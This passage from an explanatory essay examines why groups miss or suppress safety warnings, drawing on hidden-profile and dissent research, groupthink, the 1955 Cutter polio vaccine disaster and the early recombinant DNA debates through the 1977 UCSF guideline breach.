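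Many other researchers have repeated this result. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all the facts. Adding members does not solve this, because larger groups talked longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

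Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, describe a reason besides chance that facts known to only one member go unmentioned. People often use a meeting to compare and negotiate preferences, and once they agree, new facts seem pointless. Shared facts tend to come up early in a discussion, while facts known to one person become more likely to come up after the group has run through the shared ones. A hurried team that stops talking as soon as everyone agrees therefore ends the discussion before the point at which it would probably have heard the warnings.

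Greitemeyer and colleagues list experiments in which several obvious remedies failed, such as telling members to gather all the facts before stating a preference, holding them accountable for the decision, or warning them that their information differed. Groups did better when there was less information to handle, or when they knew which member to ask about what. They also did better when they believed the problem had a correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this by having students solve a murder mystery. A team that treats "is it safe enough?" as a matter of judgment may therefore share less information than one that treats it as a question with an answer. Writing things down also seems to help. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and organised all the information about each option were more likely to identify the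 best and worst options.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem because students in a laboratory cannot guess who holds which fact, whereas everyone on a drug project knows that the toxicologist has the animal data. But her colleagues may not know that she has seen something odd in the data, and they have less reason to ask if the first patients are doing well.

### Groups that start out divided

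Stasser and Titus expected that groups would share more if their members disagreed at the start, so in a second version of the experiment they gave half of each group facts that favored B and the other half facts that favored C. This did not help, and only 2 of 17 groups chose A.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues did find a benefit from dissent in a later experiment, published in 2006. They asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, and divided the facts among the students so that the best candidate looked unattractive to most of them. The researchers asked each student privately for a preference and then formed groups of three based on the answers, whereas Stasser and Titus had only divided up the information and hoped that disagreement would follow.

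| What members preferred before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had the complete facts chose correctly. In the divided groups in the middle row, nobody was right at first, but these groups still did better than groups that agreed. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. People who had to defend their choice brought up more facts, including some that favored a candidate none of them had supported.

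So a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, as Asch's experiment with the mistaken ally also suggests. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it helps to have a member who is right. The difference between the first two rows was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and about three-quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong still failed. The experimenters also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because the groups depended on the preferences people already held. And the students knew that a correct answer existed and that choosing it would enter them in a prize draw, which may have made them more willing to share facts than a team that cannot be certain who is right.

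### Appointing someone to object

If disagreement helps, a manager might assign a *devil's advocate*, a group member whose job is to argue against the favored option, whatever they personally think. The role looks attractive because it should protect that person from being called disloyal, since they are doing what they were asked to do.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups that included one of several kinds of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who listened to a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held. A likely reason is that listeners know the advocate is playing a part, so they do not have to wonder why a sensible colleague is willing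 to be unpopular, and they know they cannot change the advocate's mind.

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in which members of three-person groups took turns arguing for each of three options. These groups mentioned more facts than groups that talked freely, both facts that all members had known and facts that only one had known. With practice over four tasks, they mentioned more of the facts that only one member had known, but their decisions did not significantly improve. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that devil's advocate groups made better decisions than free discussion groups but had more ill feeling among their members. According to the paper, this ill feeling could make the decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when more of the crucial information is hidden.

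Together, the experiments support appointing an advocate to bring out more facts, but they give little reason to treat the advocate as a substitute for someone who is really worried. A team with a worried member would do better to hear that person out. A manager who has assigned someone to object may also think the objections have been dealt with.

### Why employees keep quiet

The participants in these experiments were mostly students. They were usually strangers who worked together for an hour or two, and none of them could lose a job over what they said. The experiments can show that people stay silent even when speaking up carries almost no risk, but not how much more common silence is when the person who would hear the objection also decides on promotions. Researchers who study that question have to rely on what employees are willing to tell them.

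Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often said they feared being seen as negative or as troublemakers, which would damage relationships they valued. Some thought that speaking up would make no difference. Forty interviews are too few to show how common silence is across workplaces, and keeping quiet once in a career is a minor failing. The interviews are more useful for showing what people feared. Most worried less about dismissal than about a slow loss of goodwill, which a law against retaliation can do little to prevent.

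James Detert and Amy Edmondson went further in 2011 and asked whether people stay silent because of something their own boss has done. They began with interviews at a large technology company and then used surveys of other working adults. They found that many employees follow unspoken rules that they have never tested in their current job:

- Do not criticise a project that the boss helped to create, because the boss will take it personally.
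- Do not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Do not go over the boss's head.
- Do not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

People who believed these rules more strongly reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for personality and how approachable their managers were. Even an approachable manager may therefore hear less than they expect.

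Early success would probably strengthen at least two of these rules. A leader who has just published a striking result or demonstrated a working prototype is more closely identified with the project, so criticism of it sounds more personal. The rule about solid data puts the burden of proof on the doubter, who usually doesn't have such data before a safety check because the check is meant to produce it. However, neither study tested the effect of a recent success, and both measured silence by asking people about it. They also cannot show how many of the unspoken concerns were correct.

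### Psychological safety, and why better teams reported more errors

Edmondson's best-known finding came from a study of medication errors in eight units at two hospitals, which she conducted in the early 1990s and published in 1996. She surveyed nurses about how well their teams worked and compared their answers with the number of errors a separate research team had recorded over six months. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, though she had expected better teams to make fewer errors.

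Edmondson thought good teams probably recorded more errors because they were more willing to admit them, not because they were careless. She asked a colleague who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results to observe and interview the staff. He found large differences in how openly the units talked about errors. Nurses in some units discussed mistakes routinely, while those in others expected blame. The more open units had recorded more errors.

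The study covered only eight units and could not count undetected errors, so it does not prove that the open teams made fewer mistakes. It does show that a low number of reported problems is hard to interpret, because a manager who sees no complaints may have either a safe project or a team that is afraid to speak up.

Edmondson used the term psychological safety for what the open units seemed to have. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more of it were more willing to ask for help, discuss mistakes and seek feedback, and that teams that did these things tended to perform better. Later studies in many workplaces have found similar links. Most of them compare teams at a single point in time, so it is uncertain whether psychological safety helps teams succeed. Doing well may also make a team feel safer, since its members have had fewer failures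 to blame each other for.

After an early success, team members might be at ease with one another because nobody has yet said anything unwelcome, and still be unprepared for bad news. The team could score highly on a survey taken then, but the score wouldn't show how the team would treat the first person to object.

### Groupthink and its critics

In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, Irving Janis offered a broader theory of why capable people sometimes make terrible decisions together. His leading example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved an invasion of Cuba by about 1,400 exiles, which failed within three days. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother had told him not to push his objections any further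 because the decision was made.

Janis argued that members of a close-knit group start to value agreement above a realistic look at the alternatives when the group is under stress, is cut off from outside opinion and has a leader who makes his preference known. He listed eight symptoms, including an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and members who shield the leader from unwelcome information. Such a group considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure. He contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of the same people argued more openly and Kennedy sometimes stayed away to encourage them to do so.

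Groupthink theory does not fit early success very well. Janis thought recent failure made groupthink more likely because it lowered members' confidence and made them rely on one another. A team that skips a safety check after a success is in nearly the opposite situation. Its members may have the illusion of invulnerability, but they could have got it from their results, without any unusual need for agreement.

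Tests of groupthink theory have had mixed results. James Esser reviewed 25 years of research in 1998, and Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis assessed the theory the same year. Case studies often found symptoms of groupthink in decisions that had turned out badly, but the researchers generally knew the outcomes when they looked for the symptoms. Experiments rarely produced the whole pattern. A central claim of the theory, that close-knit groups are most at risk, found little support. This is partly a limitation of the experiments, since students who have just met are not close-knit like a team of scientists or a president's cabinet.

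The part about leaders has more experimental support. In 1977 Matie Flowers trained some leaders of four-person teams to announce their preferred solution at the start, and others to ask for everyone's views first. The teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, and how well the members knew each other made little difference. Of all the remedies in these studies, this may be the easiest for a research team to try, though a leader who has just announced a success has usually revealed a preference before the meeting begins.

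## The polio vaccine of 1955: licensed on the day of the trial result

On April 12, 1955, a group of scientists advised the US government to license Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, hours after the announcement that its trial had succeeded. By later accounts, a government researcher had already found live virus in samples from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, but her warning never reached the group. Two weeks later, health officials began to receive reports of polio in children given Cutter's vaccine.

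### Why incomplete killing was the danger

Polio is a viral infection that can destroy the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Salk's team at the University of Pittsburgh grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists. The immune system can learn to recognise the killed virus and then fight off the live one. But any virus that survives the formaldehyde can cause the disease.

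Manufacturers could not simply use more formaldehyde to be safe. In the 1930s Brodie and Park, who made an earlier killed vaccine, found that treating the virus for too long made the vaccine produce less immunity, so they aimed for virus that was only just inactivated.

Salk's method relied on formaldehyde killing the virus at a predictable rate. Suppose it destroys nine-tenths of the surviving virus each day, and a batch starts with ten million live particles per cubic centimetre (cc), the size of one dose. After seven days one particle per cc is left, and after thirteen days one per million cc. No laboratory can test a million doses, so the figures for the last days are unchecked calculations. Particles shielded from the formaldehyde, for example by clumping together, die more slowly, so a batch that contains them may still be dangerous on the thirteenth day.

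Testing the finished vaccine only partly solves this. If a batch contains one live particle per 200 cc, a laboratory that tests 100 cc will find nothing about 61% of the time, yet 200,000 doses from that batch would contain about a thousand live particles. If three laboratories each test 100 cc, they will all miss the virus about 22% of the time. (These figures are invented, but they show why it mattered how many laboratories tested each batch.)

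### The 1954 field trial

Salk first tried his vaccine on 43 children at a home for disabled children. They had already had polio, so the risk was low. He then injected children without that protection at an institution for the mentally disabled, and again the results were good. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that funded him, began planning a national trial.

The companies that were to make the vaccine produced it in large batches called lots. By March 1954, two of the first six lots tested by the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control had failed, and two more had failed the manufacturers' own tests, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). William Workman, who ran the laboratory, recommended postponing the trial. *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity*, by the historian Allan Brandt (1978), quotes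 his warning that a lot might pass the tests and still contain live virus.

Workman had no legal power to stop the trial, but the foundation's advisory committee delayed it for four weeks to review more vaccine. Salk used the time to finish injecting about 7,500 children around Pittsburgh with commercially made vaccine. The foundation also agreed that a company had to produce eleven safe lots in a row before it could supply any of them.

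More than 1.8 million children took part in the trial, which began in late April. In some areas, children received either the vaccine or a placebo injection of salt water. In others, researchers compared vaccinated children with children who received no injection. Salk called the placebo comparison a "fetish of orthodoxy" and wrote that he would feel responsible for every child who received a placebo and became paralysed, but the foundation still used placebos in 84 areas. Thomas Francis, a virus researcher at the University of Michigan, agreed to evaluate the results only if he had complete control and no deadline.

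All the vaccine in the trial came from two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter and two other companies had also made lots that passed the tests, but the foundation left them out to limit variation between manufacturers. This was sensible, but it meant the trial provided no evidence about whether Cutter could make the vaccine safely.

### The announcement and the licensing meeting

Francis presented his results in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on April 12, 1955. The vaccine had been 80 to 90% effective in the areas that used placebos, and he said the trial had "powerfully affirmed" its safety. The foundation had already ordered $9 million worth of vaccine so that companies would keep producing it while awaiting the result. Before the trial, a government official had said that his colleagues would need months to assess licence applications, but "the public would want action in hours".

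A group of consultants met Workman in Ann Arbor that day to decide whether to recommend licensing. The Public Health Service report does not list their names or give the length of the meeting. The meeting cannot have been long, because Oveta Culp Hobby, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, licensed the vaccine only a few hours after Francis spoke (The Michigan Daily, 1955).

According to the Public Health Service, the consultants reviewed Francis's report and the minimum requirements for making the vaccine. They would not have learned from either how often each company's lots failed. The consultants unanimously recommended licensing, and Hobby licensed six companies. By the next day Workman's laboratory had released thirteen lots, including some of Cutter's.

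By the morning of the trial result, officials had studied the vaccine for two years, issued provisional requirements in May 1954 and inspected the companies' plants. Since January they had been receiving samples and production records from the manufacturers, so that children could have the vaccine before the summer, when polio was most common. Much of this preparation was reasonable, but officials had wrongly decided to leave out some checks.

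### Two standards of testing

The vaccine that companies sold in 1955 went through fewer checks than the vaccine in the trial.

| | Lots for the 1954 trial | Lots for sale in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for live virus | The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory tested every lot | The manufacturer tested every lot; the government laboratory tested about half in cell cultures and six in monkeys before release |
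| Consistency | Eleven safe lots in a row | No requirement |
| Failed lots | A failure interrupted the run of safe lots | Manufacturers did not have to report them |
| Approval | The foundation's advisory committee | The government laboratory, mostly from the manufacturer's records |

The Public Health Service's figures show that the government did make spot checks of the licensed vaccine, contrary to what Brandt writes, but they support his wider claim that the government relaxed the standards.

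The rule requiring eleven good lots in a row was probably the most serious loss. Cutter had discarded 9 of its 27 lots because they contained live virus. If those failures had fallen at random, the chance of eleven consecutive good lots anywhere among the 27 would have been only about 2%. Cutter might still have met the rule if most of its failures came early and it then improved, but officials would at least have had to look at its whole record. Instead, Cutter submitted records only for the lots that passed, as the law allowed.

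Victor Haas, who directed the institute that included Workman's laboratory, explained the reasoning in a May 1955 memo. He said that intensive government testing should last only until manufacturers had shown they could make a safe product, and that the government had licensed them on the basis of production experience and the field trial. This is the clearest evidence that the early result weakened a safety check. However, the government already released most vaccines on the basis of manufacturers' records. The trial's success gave officials a reason to return to that practice, and they applied it to companies whose vaccine had not been in the trial.

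### Bernice Eddy's warning

In August 1954 Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at Workman's laboratory, found that three of six samples from Cutter paralysed monkeys. She told Workman, but he did not tell the licensing committee. *Bernice Eddy*, a biographical page from Infinite Women, gives this account and describes scientific and bureaucratic chaos while Eddy's team worked around the clock. In a harsher version, from an encyclopedia article copied on Knowledge (XXG), Workman rejected her findings and moved her from polio to influenza vaccine. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither establishes why he kept the warning from the committee.

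The Public Health Service's 1955 report does not mention Eddy's finding. It says the laboratory had fully tested six regular production lots by April 12, and all had passed. This does not necessarily contradict her, because companies only began submitting those lots in January 1955, months after her tests. But anyone relying on the report would have believed the laboratory had never had reason to worry about Cutter.

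Workman probably did not stay silent out of indifference, since he had tried to postpone the trial over the same danger. He may have thought that later lots did not have the problem, or that the early samples did not matter if Cutter never sold them, but there is no good evidence for either explanation.

Eddy had taken her concern to the right person, since Workman was at the meeting on April 12. But he was the only one there who knew of it, so the consultants, like the groups in the hidden profile experiments, could not weigh it. Investigators later discovered that several manufacturers had also often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have killed it all. Each company had kept its failures to itself, and nobody had put them together.

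### The casualties

By late May the Public Health Service knew of 69 polio cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, and 59 of them involved paralysis. The rate was 17 cases per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than one per 100,000 for the other manufacturers combined. Officials also counted 35 cases among parents and siblings of children who had received Cutter's vaccine.

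Some vaccinated children would have developed polio anyway, so the investigators had to rule out coincidence. Based on earlier years, they would have expected about 5 cases among the children given Cutter's vaccine in the foundation's school clinics, but they found 35. Paralysis also began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 patients who had received Cutter's vaccine, compared with only one of ten who had received Lilly's. Monkeys injected with live virus had shown much the same pattern as the Cutter patients.

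The final counts differ:

- Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine. Both had worked on the government's investigation.
- Brandt gives 260 cases and 11 deaths.
- DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, a page from the US National Archives, gives about 200,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 deaths.
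- Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, says that 70,000 people developed mild polio.

Most of these differences come from how cases were defined. Nathanson and Langmuir counted cases that investigators had identified, while the larger figures are estimates that include people with mild symptoms or none. The figure of 164 covers only people with severe paralysis. The difference of one death remains unexplained.

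Another small trial might not have detected the problem. If Salk's 7,500 Pittsburgh children had received vaccine as dangerous as Cutter's, the chance of no polio cases would have been about 28%. Laboratory tests and records of failed lots, which put no children at risk, were therefore a better safeguard than more injections.

Wyeth's vaccine may have caused polio, as Cutter's had. Among children who received it in the foundation's clinics, officials found 11 cases when they expected 2. They thought the numbers were too small to be conclusive, but Wyeth withdrew the rest of one lot.

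### The suspension and the new tests

On April 27 the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. He could not order a recall, but Cutter agreed and notified its distributors within an hour. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025), a cabinet paper Hobby prepared for April 29 mentioned the trouble, but the cabinet did not discuss it.

A panel of experts met on April 29 and 30 and unanimously advised continuing with the other companies' vaccine. John Enders, who had shared a Nobel Prize for showing how to grow poliovirus outside nerve tissue, soon regretted supporting that advice, and on May 2 he wrote to the director of the National Institutes of Health that vaccine from any manufacturer might contain live virus. A smaller panel then examined the companies' full production records, including those for discarded lots, and thought it might be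 best to halt injections until scientists had visited every plant. Scheele recommended suspending vaccination on May 7.

The suspension was brief for some manufacturers. Officials cleared most of Parke Davis's released vaccine again on May 13 and Lilly's on May 15. At the end of May they introduced stricter rules that required more uniform sampling and more tests at two critical points in production. One of the new tests used vaccine from the final containers, in case live virus had got in after the earlier tests. The government also assigned a scientist to each plant and, according to Brandt, quadrupled the staff of its vaccine control office.

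The Public Health Service argued that repeating a manufacturer's tests adds little safety, and that more sensitive tests during production would add more. This is partly right, because repeating the tests catches some contaminated lots by checking more vaccine, but cannot make up for a method that often fails to detect live virus. The argument is still a poor defence of the old system, because officials could have asked for records of failed lots without a better test.

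Later evidence supports the decision to fix the vaccine instead of abandoning it. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* describes properly made inactivated vaccine as safe and effective, with mild side effects, and says the Cutter disaster led to modern US rules for making vaccines.

### Would a delay have cost more?

Supporters of quick licensing had a serious argument: summer was coming, and the trial had shown that the vaccine could prevent most paralytic polio. Massachusetts stopped its vaccination programme in 1955 because of the contaminated vaccine and did not restart it that year. About 4,000 people there caught polio that summer and 1,700 were paralysed, according to Brewminate's *Jonas Salk’s Battle with Anti-Vaxxers in His Time*. Cutter's vaccine paralysed about a tenth as many people in the whole country.

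The vaccine would not have prevented all of those cases, because supplies were short, the first doses went mainly to young schoolchildren, and even fully vaccinated children were not completely protected. But preventing only a tenth of the paralysis in that one state would have roughly equalled the harm done by Cutter's vaccine. A long national delay could easily have been worse than the accident.

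Officials could have found out about Cutter's failed lots without delaying the vaccine. They could have asked the companies for their full production records at any time after January, while Francis was still analysing the trial. Once the outbreak had begun, they obtained those records in about ten days. More laboratory testing would have been harder to arrange because, according to Brandt, the government had only 35 vaccine control staff.

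The hurried start also delayed vaccinations later. Time's *Cutter Verdict* (1955) reported that 6.5 million children had been vaccinated by then, instead of the planned 20 million. The suspension and the slower production that followed the new rules caused some of that shortfall. Reviewing the records for a week or two in March might have avoided part of it, though officials might not have understood how unreliable the process for killing the virus was until they compared several companies.

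### Haste, suppressed dissent or a lost warning

In a lawsuit brought for two children who caught polio from Cutter's vaccine, the jury decided that the company had not been negligent. It awarded them damages anyway, because Cutter had sold a vaccine that caused the disease it was meant to prevent. The California District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). Cutter argued that such liability would discourage new medicines, but the judges gave this little weight when a vaccine had actively caused the disease.

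The verdict makes it harder to blame the disaster on one bad manufacturer, though it does not show that Cutter behaved well. Brandt criticises the company for never asking the government or Salk for help with its failures, and that seems fair. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher who wrote a history of the case, was dissatisfied with accounts that blamed one man at Cutter, according to Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, says that Offit traces the outbreak to several causes, including that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process used to kill the virus.

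Suppressed dissent is the weakest explanation for the licensing decision, because critics had been speaking publicly for more than a year. Albert Milzer, a scientist in Chicago, had repeatedly found live virus when he tried to make the vaccine. Albert Sabin had called the trial premature, but he was easier to dismiss because he was developing a rival vaccine. Workman may have punished Eddy for her findings by removing her from polio work, but the evidence for that is thin.

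Haste explains more, because it left the consultants little time to ask questions and public excitement made delay unattractive. Yet a slower meeting would not have helped much if the consultants had reviewed the same two documents. The main failure was that they were not told that Cutter's vaccine had paralysed monkeys or that a third of its lots had failed. Workman did not pass on Eddy's warning, and the relaxed rules allowed Cutter not to report its failed lots.

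Even if the consultants had heard both facts, they might still have recommended licensing all six companies, assuming Cutter had fixed the problem. But they could have withheld Cutter's license alone. Cutter's vaccine went to only about 8% of the people vaccinated that spring, so most children would still have had their injections on time.

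## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: one experiment postponed, another done before approval

Unlike the consultants who recommended licensing Cutter's vaccine, who never heard the warning about it, biologists learning to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s heard many warnings. But they had no evidence comparable to the paralysed monkeys to show whether the danger was real. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed an experiment after another scientist telephoned to object. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet cleared, and kept working with the results after learning that it hadn't been cleared.

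### How bacteria copy a gene

Around 1970, researchers could obtain very little of any single animal gene, because one gene is a tiny fraction of the DNA in a cell. The new recombinant DNA technique used bacteria to copy the gene. It relies on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own DNA.

1. An enzyme cuts open the plasmid, and the same enzyme cuts the animal DNA. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves ends that stick to any other end it has cut.
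2. The researcher mixes the two, and a second enzyme seals the joins. Some of the rings now contain a piece of animal DNA. This mixed DNA is *recombinant DNA*.
3. The researcher adds the rings to bacteria that will take up DNA after treatment with calcium. Most bacteria take up nothing.
4. The plasmid includes a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so a dose of that antibiotic kills every bacterium without a plasmid.
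5. Each survivor grows into a colony, or *clone*, whose members all carry the same piece of animal DNA. Thirty rounds of division turn one bacterium into about a billion.

If the bacteria can also read the gene, they may make its protein. People with diabetes had a stake in the work because a tank of bacteria might one day produce human insulin.

The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* lists fears that new genes could make a harmless microbe resistant to antibiotics, able to produce a toxin, or able to cause cancer. Once a bacterium has begun to spread from person to person, health officials can't recall it as they would a bad lot of vaccine.

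### The call to Stanford

Berg's laboratory worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The virus had also contaminated some lots of polio vaccine, which was grown in monkey kidney cells. Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined him in December 1970, planned instead to put SV40's genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would make enough copies for her to study how the virus causes tumours.

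In June 1971 Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described her plan to the class. Her instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist called Robert Pollack, was alarmed that she meant to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people. He telephoned Berg on June 28. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Mertz had already passed on some of the criticism, so the call did not come as a complete surprise. (Donald Fredrickson later became director of the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the US agency that funded much of this research.)

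Berg told Discover many years later that he had been annoyed at first and had told the caller to go to hell. In Time's *Doomsday*, he listens politely. Either way, he did not accept the objection, and he had a reasonable argument. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40, and many people had received it in their polio vaccine, without apparent harm. But that record could not show what would happen if bacteria in the gut carried the virus's genes and kept copying them, because nobody had ever made such bacteria.

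Berg then spent several months asking other people what they thought. He visited virologists at NIH, one of whom remembered him admitting that some scientists saw a line that nobody should cross until they knew more. He consulted Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had taken part in discussions on the safety of biological and chemical weapons. At a summer school in Sicily, about 80 people argued over his plans until midnight. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how Berg wanted to discuss health hazards, while the students wanted to discuss whether anyone should engineer genes at all. Berg asked Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, for his opinion, but Crick didn't offer one.

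By his account in Discover, Berg decided that he could not know whether the experiment was completely safe. Pollack had not shown that the bacteria would cause cancer, and Berg did not ask him to, which was unusual for a project leader. In the autumn of 1971 Berg told his laboratory to postpone the step that would put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. He also phoned Pollack to tell him and asked him to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. When another member of the team, David Jackson, left for Michigan the following spring, the postponement became indefinite.

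Berg probably gave up less by this decision than it seems. Cobb says that Berg's real interest was the other experiment, with bacterial genes in SV40, and he did not abandon all of it. Jackson joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube in October 1971, and the resulting paper contributed to Berg's Nobel Prize in 1980. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that nobody in the laboratory tried to put the joined DNA into any living cells.

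Pollack, a critic from outside the team, does not deserve all the credit either. The dissenter inside the team was Mertz, who told Berg that she would not go on with her original project. Her reasons were broader than Pollack's. She had doubts about developing genetic engineering at all, and thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery would benefit it. Even if Berg had rejected Pollack's argument, he would have had to find someone else to do the experiment.

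Pollack successfully objected to a professor's experiment in California, but he was less free to speak up at his own laboratory. That same June, he and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* saying that a dangerous and unnecessary experiment should not be done. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack and Sambrook never sent the letter because they feared that James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, would take it as criticism and retaliate.

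### From one laboratory to a worldwide pause

The postponement soon became harder to keep. In the spring of 1972 Mertz discovered that DNA cut by EcoRI had ends that would stick together, which made joining DNA far easier. By early June she had made large amounts of combined SV40 and plasmid DNA. When she presented this work in August, someone in the audience asked whether she had put the DNA into *E. coli*. She answered that she had destroyed it in an autoclave, which sterilises with hot steam. Destroying it meant giving up a real chance to be the first person to clone a gene.

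In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of UCSF joined two pieces of bacterial DNA and copied them in *E. coli*. Later that year they did the same with frog DNA, together with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg had not known about the frog experiment and was upset to lose priority. Yi argues that the suspension of work on tumour viruses gave Boyer and Cohen their opportunity. Research in the field continued despite one laboratory's caution, but that caution did mean that the first clones contained no tumour virus.

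Some scientists thought the worry had already gone too far. Berg held a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, California, where Francis Black of Yale said that safety precautions would use up grants and delay the control of cancer. Even five or ten deaths, he said, "might be a small price" for the lives that the research would save. This was the strongest case for speed that anyone made at the time, but it assumed that the deaths would be few and that the research would succeed. Berg, meanwhile, had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies against SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to it. None had reported an illness, but the result shows that ordinary laboratory habits did little to keep a virus away from the people studying it.

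Boyer described the work with bacterial DNA at a conference in June 1973. Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to let the participants discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter. The academy gave the job to Berg, who called a small group together for one day in April 1974. Their letter, published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

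- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The letter also advised scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into a plasmid. It asked NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. Boyer and Cohen signed it, although it restricted their own field. The pause was voluntary, like those at AI companies in 2026, and Berg's group could not enforce it.

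About 150 scientists came to the second and better-known Asilomar conference, from February 24 to 27, 1975, and agreed on terms for resuming their research. David Baltimore, who opened it, told them that if they could not reach a consensus there was nobody else to turn to. He also ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of altering human beings. Some historians have criticised the organisers for reducing a social question to a technical one. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, whose course on genetic engineering Mertz had taken, but he wanted to discuss who would control the technology, and they did not invite him.

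Stanford also had a financial interest in the research, though few people at Asilomar knew it. The university had applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer technique in November 1974, during the pause. Two weeks before the conference, the official in charge of the application wrote that some Stanford scientists were worried about how the patent application would look when the university's own people were telling everyone else to "go slow".

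The guidelines NIH announced on June 23, 1976 required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They bound scientists with federal funding but not private companies. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, told legislators on January 28 that all this activity was going on although no one had demonstrated that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. By then, a laboratory in San Francisco had been breaking the guidelines for twelve days.

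### The race for the insulin gene

Two laboratory heads at UCSF, Howard Goodman and William Rutter, wanted to clone the rat insulin gene as a step towards the human one. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had the same goal. Boyer had founded Genentech in April 1976, and the company also wanted to make human insulin.

The best plasmid for the job was pBR322, from Boyer's laboratory. It was small and carried resistance to two antibiotics, ampicillin and tetracycline. Inserting foreign DNA into the middle of the tetracycline-resistance gene stops that gene from working, so a colony that survives ampicillin but dies in tetracycline contains the foreign DNA. Researchers can find such colonies without examining the DNA of every one. An older plasmid, pMB9, was more awkward to use this way.

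Neither plasmid was yet permitted for the insulin work. At NIH, an advisory committee first approved a plasmid, and the director then certified it. Laboratories could use it only after certification. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, obtained pBR322 after the committee had approved it but before the director had certified it.

| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
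| January 16 | Ullrich's experiments with pBR322 and rat insulin DNA begin |
| February 4 | UCSF scientists discover that they have broken the guidelines |
| March 3 | The experiments with pBR322 end |
| April 18 | NIH certifies pMB9 |
| Early May | The team completes the experiment again with pMB9 |
| May 23 | Rutter and Goodman announce the cloning at a press conference |
| July 6 | An NIH memo certifies pBR322 |
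| September | Nicholas Wade reports the breach in Science |
| November | Senate hearings |

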